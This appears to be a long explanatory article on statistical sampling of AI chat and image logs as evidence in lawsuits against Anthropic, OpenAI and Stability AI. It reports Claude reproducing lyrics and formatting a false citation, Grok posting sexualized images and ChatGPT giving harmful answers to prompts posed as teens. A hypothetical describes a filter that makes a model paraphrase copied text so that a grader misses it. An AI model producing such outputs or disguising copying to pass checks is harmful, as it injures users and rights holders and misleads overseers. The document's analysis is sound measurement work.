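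The judge also struck one paragraph of Chen's declaration, which called a 25% margin widely accepted and cited an article with a false title and false authors. *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025) explained that Anthropic's lawyers had asked Claude to format the citation and had missed the errors. The real article, by McGrath and Burke, recommends relative margins between 10% and 50% for rare events. Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025) fairly objected that a range does not make 25% a settled standard. But the publishers' own 5% margin was outside that range, and the article warns that margins below 10% may require impractically large samples. The judge said that the false citation had damaged the declaration's credibility, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic, which anyone can repeat.

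### What does a sample with no hits show?

A developer may report that it checked 3,000 random conversations and found no failures. The sample-size formula can't produce a usable margin of error for this result, because the estimated failure rate and its estimated standard error are both zero. That would imply that the developer knows the rate exactly.

The usual solution is to take the equation behind discovery sampling, (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and solve it for p instead of n. This gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

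p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If a sample of 3,000 conversations contains no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. At any higher rate, more than 95% of samples of that size would contain at least one failure.

Suppose the first invented chatbot's developer had run this check. With a true rate of 0.006%, a random sample of 3,000 would contain no unlawful advice about 84% of the time, even though the month's 10 million conversations included 600 failures. The developer could honestly report that the sample contained none, but the sample would rule out only totals above about 10,000 failures. A plaintiff would be wrong to tell a jury that the sample showed 10,000 failures, because that figure is an upper limit on how many there might have been, not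 an estimate of how many there were.

By the same rule, a developer that wants to show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs in fewer than one conversation in a million needs about 3 million random conversations without a failure. A single failure would leave the developer short of 95% confidence, even if the true rate were low enough, so a developer that expects a few failures should plan for a larger sample. Even if the 5 million records sampled in the Anthropic case contained no example of some behavior, a dataset of 500 million could still contain about 300.

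### One prevalence for many behaviors

The publishers correctly argued that a single assumed prevalence of 0.006% oversimplified the case, because they wanted to study many kinds of prompts and outputs. The 0.006% refers to users *asking* for lyrics. If Claude reproduced protected lyrics in a tenth of those cases, a sample of 5 million would contain about 30 such outputs, with a margin of error of around 36%.

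The publishers also wanted to know how well Claude's *guardrails*, its protections against reproducing lyrics, worked. Only requests for lyrics count in measuring that, so a sample of 5 million records provides about 300 usable records. If the guardrails failed half the time, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 6 percentage points in each direction. With Anthropic's 1 million records and 60 requests, it would extend about 13 points.

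The before-and-after comparison needs even more data. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) says the guardrails were added after the fact. Anthropic says it has long used them and later strengthened them, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Suppose Claude supplied lyrics in response to 50% of requests before the suit and 35% afterward. With 150 requests from each period, the uncertainty in the difference would be about 11 percentage points, small enough to detect the 15-point drop. With the nine earlier and 51 later requests in Anthropic's proposed sample, the uncertainty would be about 35 points, too large to detect it. This is a better reason for a larger sample than the publishers' general preference for precision.

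Anthropic's best reply was that the publishers were contradicting themselves. Their complaint alleged that "countless users" had asked for lyrics and that millions of records contained the word "lyric". If requests for lyrics were that common, a sample of 1 million records would be enough. At a prevalence of 0.1%, for instance, the sample would contain about 1,000 such requests and give a relative margin of error of about 6%.

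However, the two sides may have been counting different things. If 2 million of 500 million records contained "lyric", the share would be 0.4%, or 67 times the assumed prevalence. But some of those users might have wanted Claude to write a new song or explain what a lyric means, rather than provide an existing song's words. The parties needed to define a hit before they could agree on its prevalence. The categories of output at issue were still unclear in late October 2026, when the judge in the main case complained of being unable to get clear answers about them, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

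Some of the hits may also come from the publishers' investigators, whose prompts are not ordinary use. The judge later told the publishers to count their own prompts in the sample, according to Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025).

### Rare events that matter

The publishers also argued that 1 million records would be too few to capture rare events central to the case. Their example was an Anthropic founder using Claude to look for the publishers' lyrics, which they said contradicted the company's claim that it had not designed Claude for that purpose. A single record of this kind could be more persuasive than any estimate of how often such events occur.

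But a random sample is a poor way to look for the founder's request. Suppose it was one record in a dataset of 500 million. Anthropic's sample would have a 0.2% chance of including it, the court's sample 1%, and the publishers' sample of 24.5 million records 4.9%. If there were ten such records, the publishers' sample would still miss all of them 60% of the time.

A targeted search would do much better, and the publishers had already won some of the information they needed for one. In March 2025 Judge van Keulen told Anthropic to provide the usernames and email addresses of its own employees and agents, but let it anonymize other users. She also ordered searches of the full six months for records with "lyrics" within 20 words of a song title from the suit. These searches eventually produced about 15,000 records. The records could prove individual events that the random sample would almost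 certainly miss, but could not show whether requests for lyrics were typical.

### Who bears the burden of a larger sample?

US courts limit discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, when its burden outweighs its likely benefit. Anthropic argued that a sample much larger than 1 million would cost more to process and review than it was worth. Chen went further and wrote that statisticians consider unnecessarily large samples an "unethical waste of resources." That objection is strongest in medical trials, where every additional participant may be exposed to some risk. Copying another million log records is not free, but it is a much smaller burden.

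Review also takes less time than the sample sizes suggest, because nobody reads every record. At one minute each, 5 million records would take more than 83,000 hours. If software flagged the 0.4% that contained "lyric", reading those 20,000 would take about 330 hours. The same method would take about 1,630 hours for the publishers' 24.5 million records. Companies with this much at stake could afford either review, so cost alone is not a strong reason to stop at 1 million.

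Privacy is a better reason for restraint. Every additional record exposes something a user wrote to Claude, usually about a subject unrelated to song lyrics. Van Keulen recognized that users had a privacy interest and considered it impractical, if not impossible, for Anthropic to redact every pair. Reducing the margin of error from 11.3% to 5% would have meant increasing the sample from 5 million records to 24.5 million, exposing another 19.5 million to the other side's lawyers. In a dataset of 500 million, this would have narrowed the estimated number of lyric requests from 26,600–33,400 to 28,500–31,500. That difference seems unlikely to change whether a court considered such requests typical. Even Anthropic's range, about 22,400 to 37,600, would have been good enough for that question, and the stronger case for 5 million rests on the guardrails.

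A court that is unsure how much precision it will need can order the developer to keep more records than it hands over. Mealey's *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (2026) reported in July that a federal judge in California had ordered Anthropic to preserve more than 500 million randomly chosen Claude prompts and outputs in a dispute over AI and song lyrics. Storage costs money and creates privacy risks. But a preserved random pool lets the parties start with a modest sample and draw more if it contains too few examples of the behavior at issue, which they couldn't do if the developer had deleted the logs.

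## What can make a large sample misleading?

Sample size formulas account only for chance error. Other errors don't shrink as the sample grows. If records are missing, if one period has too much weight or if reviewers count the wrong things, 20 million records can mislead as badly as 20,000. In their copyright suits against OpenAI, The New York Times and other publishers obtained 20 million ChatGPT conversations, four times the number of records in the Concord sample. The publishers are now asking the court to stop OpenAI from relying on those conversations.

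### Do people delete different conversations?

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging among other things that ChatGPT reproduces its articles. OpenAI kept most conversations but continued to delete those that users had erased or marked as temporary. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered the company to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete.

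OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that it already held tens of billions of conversations and that the deleted ones would add nothing useful. Wang answered that OpenAI was assuming there was no material difference between deleted and retained logs. At a hearing in January, she had described a hypothetical user who gets around the Times's paywall through ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If many users do this, the conversations most likely to show copying are also the most likely to be deleted.

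In a brief later that month, OpenAI (2025) called the difference speculative. The publishers had not identified one outside user who obtained their articles this way, let alone one who then deleted the evidence. OpenAI offered to test for a difference with two random samples, one of the conversations it normally keeps and one that also included conversations it would normally delete. The publishers rejected the offer.

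The idea was reasonable, but the design was weak because mixing the deleted conversations with a much larger number of retained ones dilutes any difference between them. Suppose that deleted conversations are 10% of all conversations and contain copied text twice as often as retained ones, 0.012% of the time instead of 0.006%. The mixed sample would then have a rate of 0.0066%. Each sample would need about 13 million conversations before the gap between 0.006% and 0.0066% exceeded the 95% margin of error. Comparing deleted conversations directly with retained ones would require only about 190,000 of each.

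Either test could cover only conversations OpenAI still had, since the company says it cannot retrieve deleted ones. By May 2025, news of the lawsuit might also have changed what people chose to delete. Wang ordered a sampling exercise on the question, but the results are blacked out in the public version of a later motion.

When records are permanently lost, an expert can still calculate how different they would have to be from the surviving records to change the answer. If 10% of conversations are missing, they would need to contain copied text at 11 times the rate of the rest to double the overall rate. A court that finds this implausible can use the sample with some confidence. If half the conversations were missing, three times the rate would be enough.

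### From 1.4 billion logs to 20 million

The publishers' first proposal, in May 2025, involved more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered up to 20 million. In July the publishers asked the court for 120 million, but they eventually accepted 20 million as a first step and kept the right to ask for more. In August they gave OpenAI a list of nearly 20 million conversations they had selected from a file of basic data such as dates.

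A random sample of 20 million conversations was large enough to estimate an overall rate. The publishers' expert estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were relevant, so the sample would contain between 200 and 1,200 relevant conversations, for a relative margin of error between about 14% and 6%. With 120 million conversations, the margin would have been between about 6% and 2%. The larger sample would have been more useful for comparing months or individual newspapers, because 200 relevant conversations spread evenly over the sample's two years would come to only about eight a month.

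The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample of 20 million comes from consumer ChatGPT logs between December 2022 and November 2024 and excludes temporary chats, deleted chats and the business product ChatGPT Enterprise. Increasing the sample to 120 million would not have added any of these.

### Why the court ordered more than the search hits

In October 2025 the publishers asked for the whole sample. OpenAI proposed to search it by keyword and hand over only the conversations related to the publishers' articles. Objecting to the order that followed, OpenAI (2025) argued that millions of people would lose their privacy for no legitimate purpose, and that the publishers themselves conceded that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with their claims. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) added that the publishers had recently called it disproportionate to request 82,150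 of one party's own logs.

Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed. She later held that conversations without any copied text were still relevant to fair use, OpenAI's defense that it used the articles lawfully. That defense depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for and whether it competes with newspapers. Conversations about recipes or homework could help OpenAI on both points, so it would be unfair to let the company describe them to a jury if the publishers had never seen them.

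District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed the order in January 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he found that Wang had adequately weighed users' privacy. The reduction to 20 million logs, the removal of identifying details and an existing protective order limited the intrusion.

OpenAI's proposal would have been more persuasive if the case had depended only on the number of copied articles, since the denominator of 20 million conversations was known without reading them all. But a list of hits does not show what the search missed, such as an article that ChatGPT reproduced with a few words changed. The parties could have checked for misses as an auditor would, by reading a random sample of the conversations that the search had not flagged.

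That sample would have to be much larger than lawyers might expect. If 3,000 unflagged conversations contained no copied text, the rule of three would still allow for about 20,000 misses in 20 million, far more than the 1,200 relevant conversations that the publishers expected at most. To rule out more than 300 misses, the parties would need to find no copied text in 200,000 unflagged conversations. That is still only 1% of the 20 million, so a court that needs only a count of copied articles could protect the other 99% this way.

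### Replaced, redacted and older logs

OpenAI did not deliver all the conversations on the publishers' list. In their motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026), the publishers allege that OpenAI replaced more than a million because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. They describe each group as 5% of the sample, but 731,402 is 3.7% of 20 million, so the total is closer to 9% than to the 10% they allege.

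Which conversations OpenAI replaced matters more. The publishers say the changes left too few in which ChatGPT had searched the web and based its answer on the pages it found. Such conversations would probably contain text from recent news articles most often. If the replaced conversations contained copied text no more often than their substitutes, the replacement did not lower the rate of copying in the sample. If they contained it ten times as often, the rate in the original sample would have been about 1.8 times the rate in the one OpenAI delivered.

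The first delivery, in December 2025, also had more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per conversation. OpenAI had applied them with an AI tool and described them as "intentionally robust", but Wang called the data unusable. OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in late January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say this version still hides some of their names and web addresses, so a search for those will miss conversations in the sample.

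Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, all from before it introduced a filter to block the copying of protected books and articles. OpenAI had resisted handing over such collections, calling them incomplete and unrepresentative. It was right that these logs cannot show how often ChatGPT copies articles now, though they could show how often it did so without the filter, and whether the filter worked. According to the publishers, none of these older conversations involved a web search, so the logs don't help with copying during searches.

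The publishers filed the sanctions motion on July 9, 2026. They want the court to bar OpenAI from using the 20 million conversations for any purpose, while still letting the publishers use them to show how ChatGPT works. They also want the court to find that the logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" copying, and to tell the jury so. They mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the court for two years that it couldn't search its logs for their articles, when it already had tools to do so.

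OpenAI replied on August 14 that the publishers had mischaracterized events and were attacking routine practices (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). Microsoft, OpenAI's co-defendant, warned that sanctions could unfairly harm its own case (Whitford, *Microsoft joins OpenAI in opposing US sanctions motion against ChatGPT maker*, 2026). OpenAI's running account of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, has entries up to October 30, 2026, and lists no ruling on the motion.

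The request to let only one side use the sample makes some statistical sense. A skewed sample can still prove that ChatGPT copied a particular article, but it can't prove that copying is rare, which is what OpenAI would want to use it for. The request for a finding of systematic copying is harder to justify as a matter of evidence, because missing records leave the rate of copying uncertain and do not show that it was high. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37 lets a judge penalize a party that disobeyed an order by treating a disputed fact as established, but it would be a mistake to cite such a finding later as a measurement.

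### Weighting groups of different sizes

Combining the 88 million older conversations with the 20 million to calculate a single rate would be misleading. More than four fifths of those 108 million conversations would come from the period before the filter, whatever share of ChatGPT's use that period represents.

A simpler, invented case shows the size of the error. A developer has 500 million records, 50 million from before a new filter and 450 million from after it. The model copied protected text in 0.02% of the earlier records and 0.004% of the later ones. An expert draws 2.5 million records at random from each period and finds copied text in 500 of the earlier records and 100 of the later ones.

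Simply pooling the samples gives 600 hits in 5 million, or 0.012%. But the earlier period supplied half the sample and only a tenth of the population. To correct for this, the expert multiplies each period's rate by its share of the population and adds the results:

(0.1 × 0.02%) + (0.9 × 0.004%) = 0.0056%

The pooled rate is more than twice the true rate. Applied to all 500 million records, it gives an estimate of 60,000 hits, when there were 28,000. Drawing 25 million records from each period would produce the same wrong answer with a narrower margin of error, which would make it look more reliable.

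Equal samples still suit a before-and-after comparison, as in the Concord case, and they reduce precision only slightly. The correctly weighted estimate has a relative margin of error of about 13%, compared with 12% for one random sample of 5 million from the whole population. The expert only has to report each period's rate and size so that anyone can redo the calculation.

Weighting can also partly correct a sample that has too few records of one type. If OpenAI's own data showed what share of conversations involved a web search, an expert could give more weight to the web-search conversations that remain in the sample. This works only if those conversations resemble the ones OpenAI deleted. Weighting can't account for temporary chats, because the sample contains none.

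### When many records come from one user

A heavy user may repeat the same request dozens of times. This repetition can make an estimate less certain, depending on how the investigator drew the sample and what the estimate is for.

Repeated hits from the same people do no harm if the investigator draws *records* at random and wants to know how many hits the stored logs contain. Suppose a sample of 5 million records contains 300 hits, ten from each of 30 people. The relative margin of error for the total number of hits is 11.3%, just as it would be if the hits came from 300 different people.

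But that margin is wrong if the claim is about users in general or about next month. The evidence for those claims comes from only 30 people, and counting each person's ten hits as one observation gives a margin of about 36%. If three of the 30 stopped using the model, a tenth of the hits would disappear. A developer could fairly argue that the 300 hits reflect the habits of a few people, and a plaintiff could fairly reply that the model copied the text all 300 times.

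Repetition also matters when the investigator draws *users* at random and takes all their records. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of records per user and ρ (rho) measures how alike one user's records are. Rho ranges from 0, if they are no more alike than records from different users, to 1, if they are all the same. Suppose an investigator draws 20,000 users with 50 conversations each, a million in total, and ρ is 0.05. The design effect is 3.45, so the million conversations are only as informative as about 290,000 drawn independently. If ρ were 1, they would be as informative as 20,000.

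Sampling by user is still the right method when the court needs to know how many people a behavior affected. The expert should then calculate the margin of error from the number of users. A developer that removes names from its logs should mark all of a user's records with the same random code, so that experts can count users and exclude a litigant's own test accounts without learning who anyone is.

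### When a small labeling error overwhelms a rare behavior

The software or AI model that labels a large sample makes two kinds of error. *Sensitivity* is the share of real hits that it correctly flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless records that it correctly leaves alone. If the true rate of hits is p, the share of records that it flags is:

observed = (p × sensitivity) + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

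Rearranging this gives an estimate of the true rate, which Rogan and Gladen (1978) published for disease screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*:

p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose 5 million records contain 300 real hits, and a classifier has 95% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. It would find 285 of the hits and wrongly flag 0.1% of the other 4,999,700 records, or about 5,000. Even with a classifier this accurate, an expert who reported all 5,285 flagged records as hits would overstate the rate by a factor of almost 18.

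The correction recovers the 300 hits if the expert knows the specificity exactly. The next table shows the results when the expert assumes 99.9% but the true specificity is slightly different.

| Real specificity | Records flagged | Estimate of hits after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 99.91% | 4,785 | −227 |
| 99.90% | 5,285 | 300 |
| 99.89% | 5,785 | 827 |

An error of a hundredth of a percentage point in specificity nearly triples the estimate or makes it negative, which is impossible. To measure specificity that precisely, the expert would have to check about 384,000 records known to be harmless. So for rare behaviors, the formula is mainly useful as a warning that a tiny error in specificity can make the estimate badly wrong.

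The practical solution is for people to read every record the classifier flags. At a minute each, 5,285 records take about 88 hours, and careful reading removes most of the 5,000 false hits. To estimate how many real cases the classifier missed, the expert can test it on a few hundred known examples. If it finds 95% of them, dividing the 285 confirmed hits by 0.95 gives an estimated total of 300 real cases, of which it missed about 15. The known examples have to resemble real use, because a classifier that catches every word-for-word copy may miss most of the lightly edited ones.

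### Deciding what counts

Reading the records helps only if readers know what they are looking for. In the Concord case, the categories of output were still unclear in October 2026, three years after the publishers sued. Law360 reports that at a hearing that month, District Judge Eumi Lee called this an "overarching concern" and described Anthropic's fair use arguments as "slippery".

The judge was discussing fair use, not the sample of 5 million records, but a count of hits depends on the same categories. One reviewer might count only a complete song, another a single line, and a third a new song in the same style. One could report a rate many times higher than another's from the same records. For copied lyrics, the parties could agree in advance on a written definition that states how many consecutive words make a hit, whether a line quoted in a review counts, and what to do when the user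 pasted in the lyrics first. If they can't agree, the expert can report a separate count for each category and leave the judge to decide which ones matter legally.

Even with a written definition, reviewers make mistakes and may favor the side that pays them. In *blind double labeling*, two people label each record without seeing each other's answers. Neither knows which side hired the other or whether a record comes from before or after a safeguard was introduced. A third person resolves disagreements.

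The expert should report how often the two reviewers agreed on the records that at least one of them flagged. Overall agreement is almost meaningless when the behavior is rare. If two reviewers each flag 10 of 10,000 records, with no overlap, they agree on 99.8% of all records even though they disagree about every record that either of them flagged.

An AI grader needs the same checks and some additional ones. People should label a random selection of the records without seeing the grader's labels, and the expert should compare the two sets. The expert should also fix the grader's version and instructions before seeing any results, and run it twice on some records, since its answers can vary by chance. A single AI grader can apply one odd reading of an unclear definition consistently to all 5 million records, whereas two human reviewers often reveal the problem by disagreeing.

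Grader errors are especially likely to distort a before-and-after comparison. Suppose a filter does not reduce copying but makes the model change a few words in each line. If the grader's sensitivity falls from 95% to 60% as a result, and each period has 300 real hits, the grader would detect 285 before the filter and 180 after. The developer could then announce a 37% reduction that never happened. To prevent this, the expert has to measure the grader's errors separately for each period.

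### Two figures from the same campaign group

Regulators often receive figures from outside groups before they can obtain a developer's logs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online harm, has published two widely reported figures about AI models, one from a random sample and the other from prompts its researchers wrote.

*Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) covers 11 days from December 29, 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted about 4.6 million images on the social network X. CCDH drew 20,000 of them at random and used an AI tool to identify the sexualized ones. It projected that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images, or 65%, were sexualized, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

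The sample was easily large enough for the first figure. About 13,000 of the 20,000 images (65%) must have been sexualized, so chance alone leaves an uncertainty of only about 30,000 images in 3 million. Labeling errors matter more. If the AI tool had 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the corrected share would be about 67%, or some 70,000 more images, which would hardly change anyone's view of the problem.

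The figure for children is less reliable. It is based on about 100 images, so chance alone gives it a range of roughly 18,500 to 27,500. A false-alarm rate of 0.5% could also produce 100 detections in a sample that contained no such images. People can check 100 images individually, so a regulator should ask for the results of that check before relying on the estimate.

CCDH's definition is broad and includes people in underwear or swimwear. The group also didn't examine the prompts, so the 3 million include images of invented people as well as altered photographs of real ones. The number therefore can't be used as a count of victims. It applies to the images Grok posted on X during those 11 days, when the feature was getting unusual public attention, and can't be projected to the rest of the year or to images that people made privately in Grok's own app.

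X responded to the wider scandal in mid-January, before the estimate appeared. It said that it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people on X to put them in revealing clothing, and that it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation. Musk said he knew of no naked underage images from Grok, "literally zero." His statement and CCDH's estimate could both be true, because an image of a child in a swimsuit could meet the group's definition.

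For its earlier report, *Fake Friend* (2025), CCDH wrote 60 prompts for ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds in ChatGPT itself, then sent the prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's interface for software developers. They judged 53% of the resulting 1,200 responses to be harmful.

The 1,200 responses give a good estimate for those 60 prompts, within about three percentage points. They are much less informative about other questions on the same subjects, because they average 20 per prompt. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 10.5 and the 1,200 responses are worth about 114 independent ones. Even that figure is generous, because it assumes the prompts were selected at random, when the researchers chose them. The developer interface may also lack some of the protections in the ChatGPT app.

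OpenAI told the Associated Press that it was still working on how ChatGPT recognizes and responds to sensitive situations, and it didn't directly dispute the findings. Like the invented tester's 20%, the 53% is not a rate in ordinary use, so OpenAI could fairly have objected to a headline saying that ChatGPT gives teenagers harmful advice half the time. The figure is good evidence that ChatGPT handled such questions badly, which matters in a product open to teenagers. But the 53% and Grok's 65% don't show that the two products were about equally harmful, because the first comes from answers to 60 deliberately difficult prompts and the second from a random sample of what Grok actually posted.

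## How have courts treated outputs produced for a lawsuit?

Lawsuits over AI outputs usually begin with examples that the claimant's own lawyers or investigators obtained long before anyone samples the logs. Defendants tend to reply that nobody else would have typed those prompts. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the English High Court examined that argument separately for each version of Stability's model.

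Getty Images licenses photographs and watermarks the previews on its websites with its own name or that of its iStock brand. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text prompts, was trained on data that included watermarked Getty previews, so it sometimes put a Getty or iStock watermark, often distorted, on the pictures it generated. Getty sued Stability AI for trade mark infringement, among other things.

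### One watermark for each version

Getty and Stability agreed that Getty had to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that each version of the model had produced at least one Getty watermark and one iStock watermark in the United Kingdom. Evidence about one version couldn't prove this for another, because Stability had trained them on different data with different filters.

Getty did not have to prove how often watermarks appeared, because Stability chose not to plead that they were too rare to matter legally. Stability argued instead that Getty hadn't shown that any British user had ever received one, and that watermarks appeared only through the user's "wilful contrivance". Smith called this the threshold issue.

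Getty's solicitor, Emma Varty, and its expert, Professor Farid, had run experiments with four kinds of prompt:

- captions copied word for word from Getty's websites
- the same captions after ChatGPT had reworded them
- prompts that Varty wrote in the style of the captions, about real or imaginary events
- short prompts containing "news photo" or "vector art", which Varty thought might produce watermarks

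The next table counts the watermarked pictures on which Getty relied. The last column combines the last two kinds of prompt.

| Version | Copied captions | Reworded captions | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 1.3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 1.4 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| 2.0 | 8 | none listed | 8 |
| 2.1 | 9 | 9 | 4 |

These counts have no denominator, so they can't show that version 2.1 produced watermarks more often than version 1.3. Farid accepted that watermarks became less frequent in later versions. The judgment does give a denominator for the two newest versions, SD XL and 1.6, with which Getty made 2,600 attempts using prompts designed to produce watermarks and got none. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.12% on the watermark rate for such prompts.

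Getty obtained one watermark from SD XL and three from version 1.6 in separate experiments for its copyright claim. Three of the four prompts that produced them were copied or reworded captions, and the fourth contained the words "Getty Images".

Stability's expert, Professor Brox, compared Getty's experiments to an "adversarial attack", though not as a criticism, and considered them valid as "a proof of existence". Farid agreed that they could not measure how likely a user was to see a watermark. In a joint statement, the two experts said that Getty's prompts "likely over-estimate the general prevalence of watermarks". Stable Diffusion was trained on Getty's pictures, so a Getty caption was more likely than most prompts to produce a watermark.

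Results also depended on which captions were used as prompts. Stability ran 525 prompts that customers had typed into Getty's own image generator and that matched Getty captions. It made about 2,100 pictures on each of four versions of its model, including 1.4 and 2.1, and found only one possible watermark. Varty had taken her captions from an American lawsuit and believed that they were in the training data, which may explain why they produced watermarks so much more often.

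### Would a real user type the same prompt?

Both parties accepted that the experiments helped Getty only if the prompts represented what real users type. Farid reported finding Getty captions among the prompts on a public forum for Midjourney, a rival image generator, but he conceded under cross-examination that his example was not a word-for-word copy.

Getty then relied on 470,000 prompts from its own generator, of which 690 (0.15%) matched a caption by at least five words. Stability drew a random sample of 10,000 prompts from those that users had sent to SD XL and version 1.6 on three days in 2025. Only one matched a caption by at least five words, and it was a phrase anyone might write, "a flower in the middle of the desert". Matches of at least ten words occurred about eight times per 10,000 prompts in Getty's data and never in Stability's sample. If both groups of users had behaved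 alike, a random sample of 10,000 prompts would have had only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of containing no such match. Getty's own witness accepted that Stable Diffusion's users behave differently from users of Getty's generator.

Getty objected that 10,000 prompts were too few. Smith rejected the objection because Getty had agreed to the sampling plan, had picked the three days and had earlier proposed a sample of the same total size.

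The objection had some statistical merit. Finding no long matches in 10,000 prompts is still consistent with a rate of up to about three in 10,000. Even a tenth of that rate would mean that users had made about 5,000 pictures from captions on DreamStudio, Stability's own website for the model, which Getty said had produced 170 million pictures by October 2022. The sampled users were also working with newer versions, more than two years later. But Getty had the burden of proof, and Smith found only that there was no evidence of anyone pasting in a caption. She therefore gave no weight to the copied captions, the reworded ones or the imitations.

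Smith did accept the short prompts. In August 2022 a user had posted pictures on Reddit after asking for "vector art", and at least one clearly had an iStock watermark. The next month, Stability's founder received an email saying that prompts with that phrase "very frequently" produced the watermark. For "news photo", Getty had only one real example, a picture of Donald Trump behind bars made with version 1.5, which was not part of the case. Smith inferred that users of the other versions would have tried the phrase too, because people often add stock phrases to make a picture look realistic.

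Getty needed both its experiments and the public posts to win this point. The posts showed that real people used the phrases, and the experiments showed what the disputed versions produced in response. A claimant with only a few outputs from actual use can likewise combine them with demonstrations.

Stability also failed to persuade the judge, Smith, that ordinary prompts were harmless. The company took 1,000 random prompts from a public collection written by users of the earliest versions of its model, and made four pictures from each prompt on four versions. None of the pictures had a watermark, but if each prompt counts as one observation, that result is still consistent with a rate of up to about 0.3%, or some 510,000 of the 170 million DreamStudio pictures. Both experts thought the collection leaned towards artists, and Brox agreed that it probably understated how often watermarks appeared.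 Smith considered the experiment of "extremely limited value" for estimating how likely they were. The experts said a reliable rate would require a much larger test on real prompts, which neither side had run.

### What the judge found for each version

Getty's file of in-use outputs contained 26 pictures with Getty watermarks and some with iStock watermarks. Only six pictures were identified with a specific version of Stable Diffusion. Five were from version 2.1, and Getty conceded that the watermark on one of these was too blurred to infringe. The known prompts for 2.1 were ordinary requests, such as "photo of two girls hugging". The sixth picture was supposedly from SD XL, but a Stability employee had shared it internally more than a month before any version of that model was public. Smith held that it proved nothing about the model Stability later released.

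None of the users was known to be British. The judge did not think this mattered, because nobody suggested that the model worked differently in another country. Stability's lawyers had also conceded that watermarks from the earliest versions were "non-trivial" in number. Smith reached these conclusions on whether at least one real user in the UK had probably received a watermark:

| Version | Getty watermark | iStock watermark |
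|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | Yes | No |
| SD XL and 1.6 | No | No |

For the two newest versions, SD XL and 1.6, Smith relied partly on the absence of user complaints. Users had complained on Reddit about earlier versions, but Getty's staff and lawyers searched Reddit, Twitter and Discord and found no complaints about either of the newer ones after release. Internal messages also showed Stability removing watermarked pictures from the training data before it released SD XL. Getty replied that people just throw away a picture spoiled by a watermark. Most people probably do, but that was equally true when users were complaining about the older versions.

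Getty could have looked for better evidence. Stability held more than 243 million pictures that DreamStudio users had generated. Its lawyers said in 2024 that these would take 472 hours to transfer and be "incredibly expensive" to store, and Getty decided not to ask for them. Smith pointed out that Getty could have analyzed them "or even" sampled them. At the same speed, a random million would have taken about two hours to transfer, and software could have searched them for watermarks. If the software had found none, Getty could have concluded with 95% confidence that no more than about 730 of the 243 million had watermarks. One clear watermark from SD XL or version 1.6 would have given Getty the real-world example it lacked.

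Getty won less because it had not established how often outputs carried its watermarks. Smith found some trade mark infringement by the older versions but called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope". She could not tell how many similar watermarks users had received, and she refused additional damages partly because Getty had not shown widespread infringement.

The appeal has not changed this. In December 2025, in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Smith refused Stability permission to challenge her findings about use in the UK, but allowed Getty to appeal on a separate copyright question, whether the model itself is an "infringing copy". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* describes Getty's appeal as reaching the Court of Appeal.

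### Giving notice of an experiment

Each side in the Getty case knew about the other's experiments in advance. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 63A*, which contains English rules for intellectual property claims, a party that wants to prove a fact by an experiment conducted for litigation must serve a notice that states the fact and gives full particulars of the experiment. The other side then has 21 days to say whether it admits the fact, and it may ask to watch the experiment repeated. If it doesn't admit the fact, the first party must ask the court for permission to rely on the experiment.

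The rule appears in the direction's section on patents, but the court in the Getty case used the same kind of notice. The parties exchanged notices in December 2024 and replies in January. In March, three months before the trial, Stability added experiments to answer Getty's.

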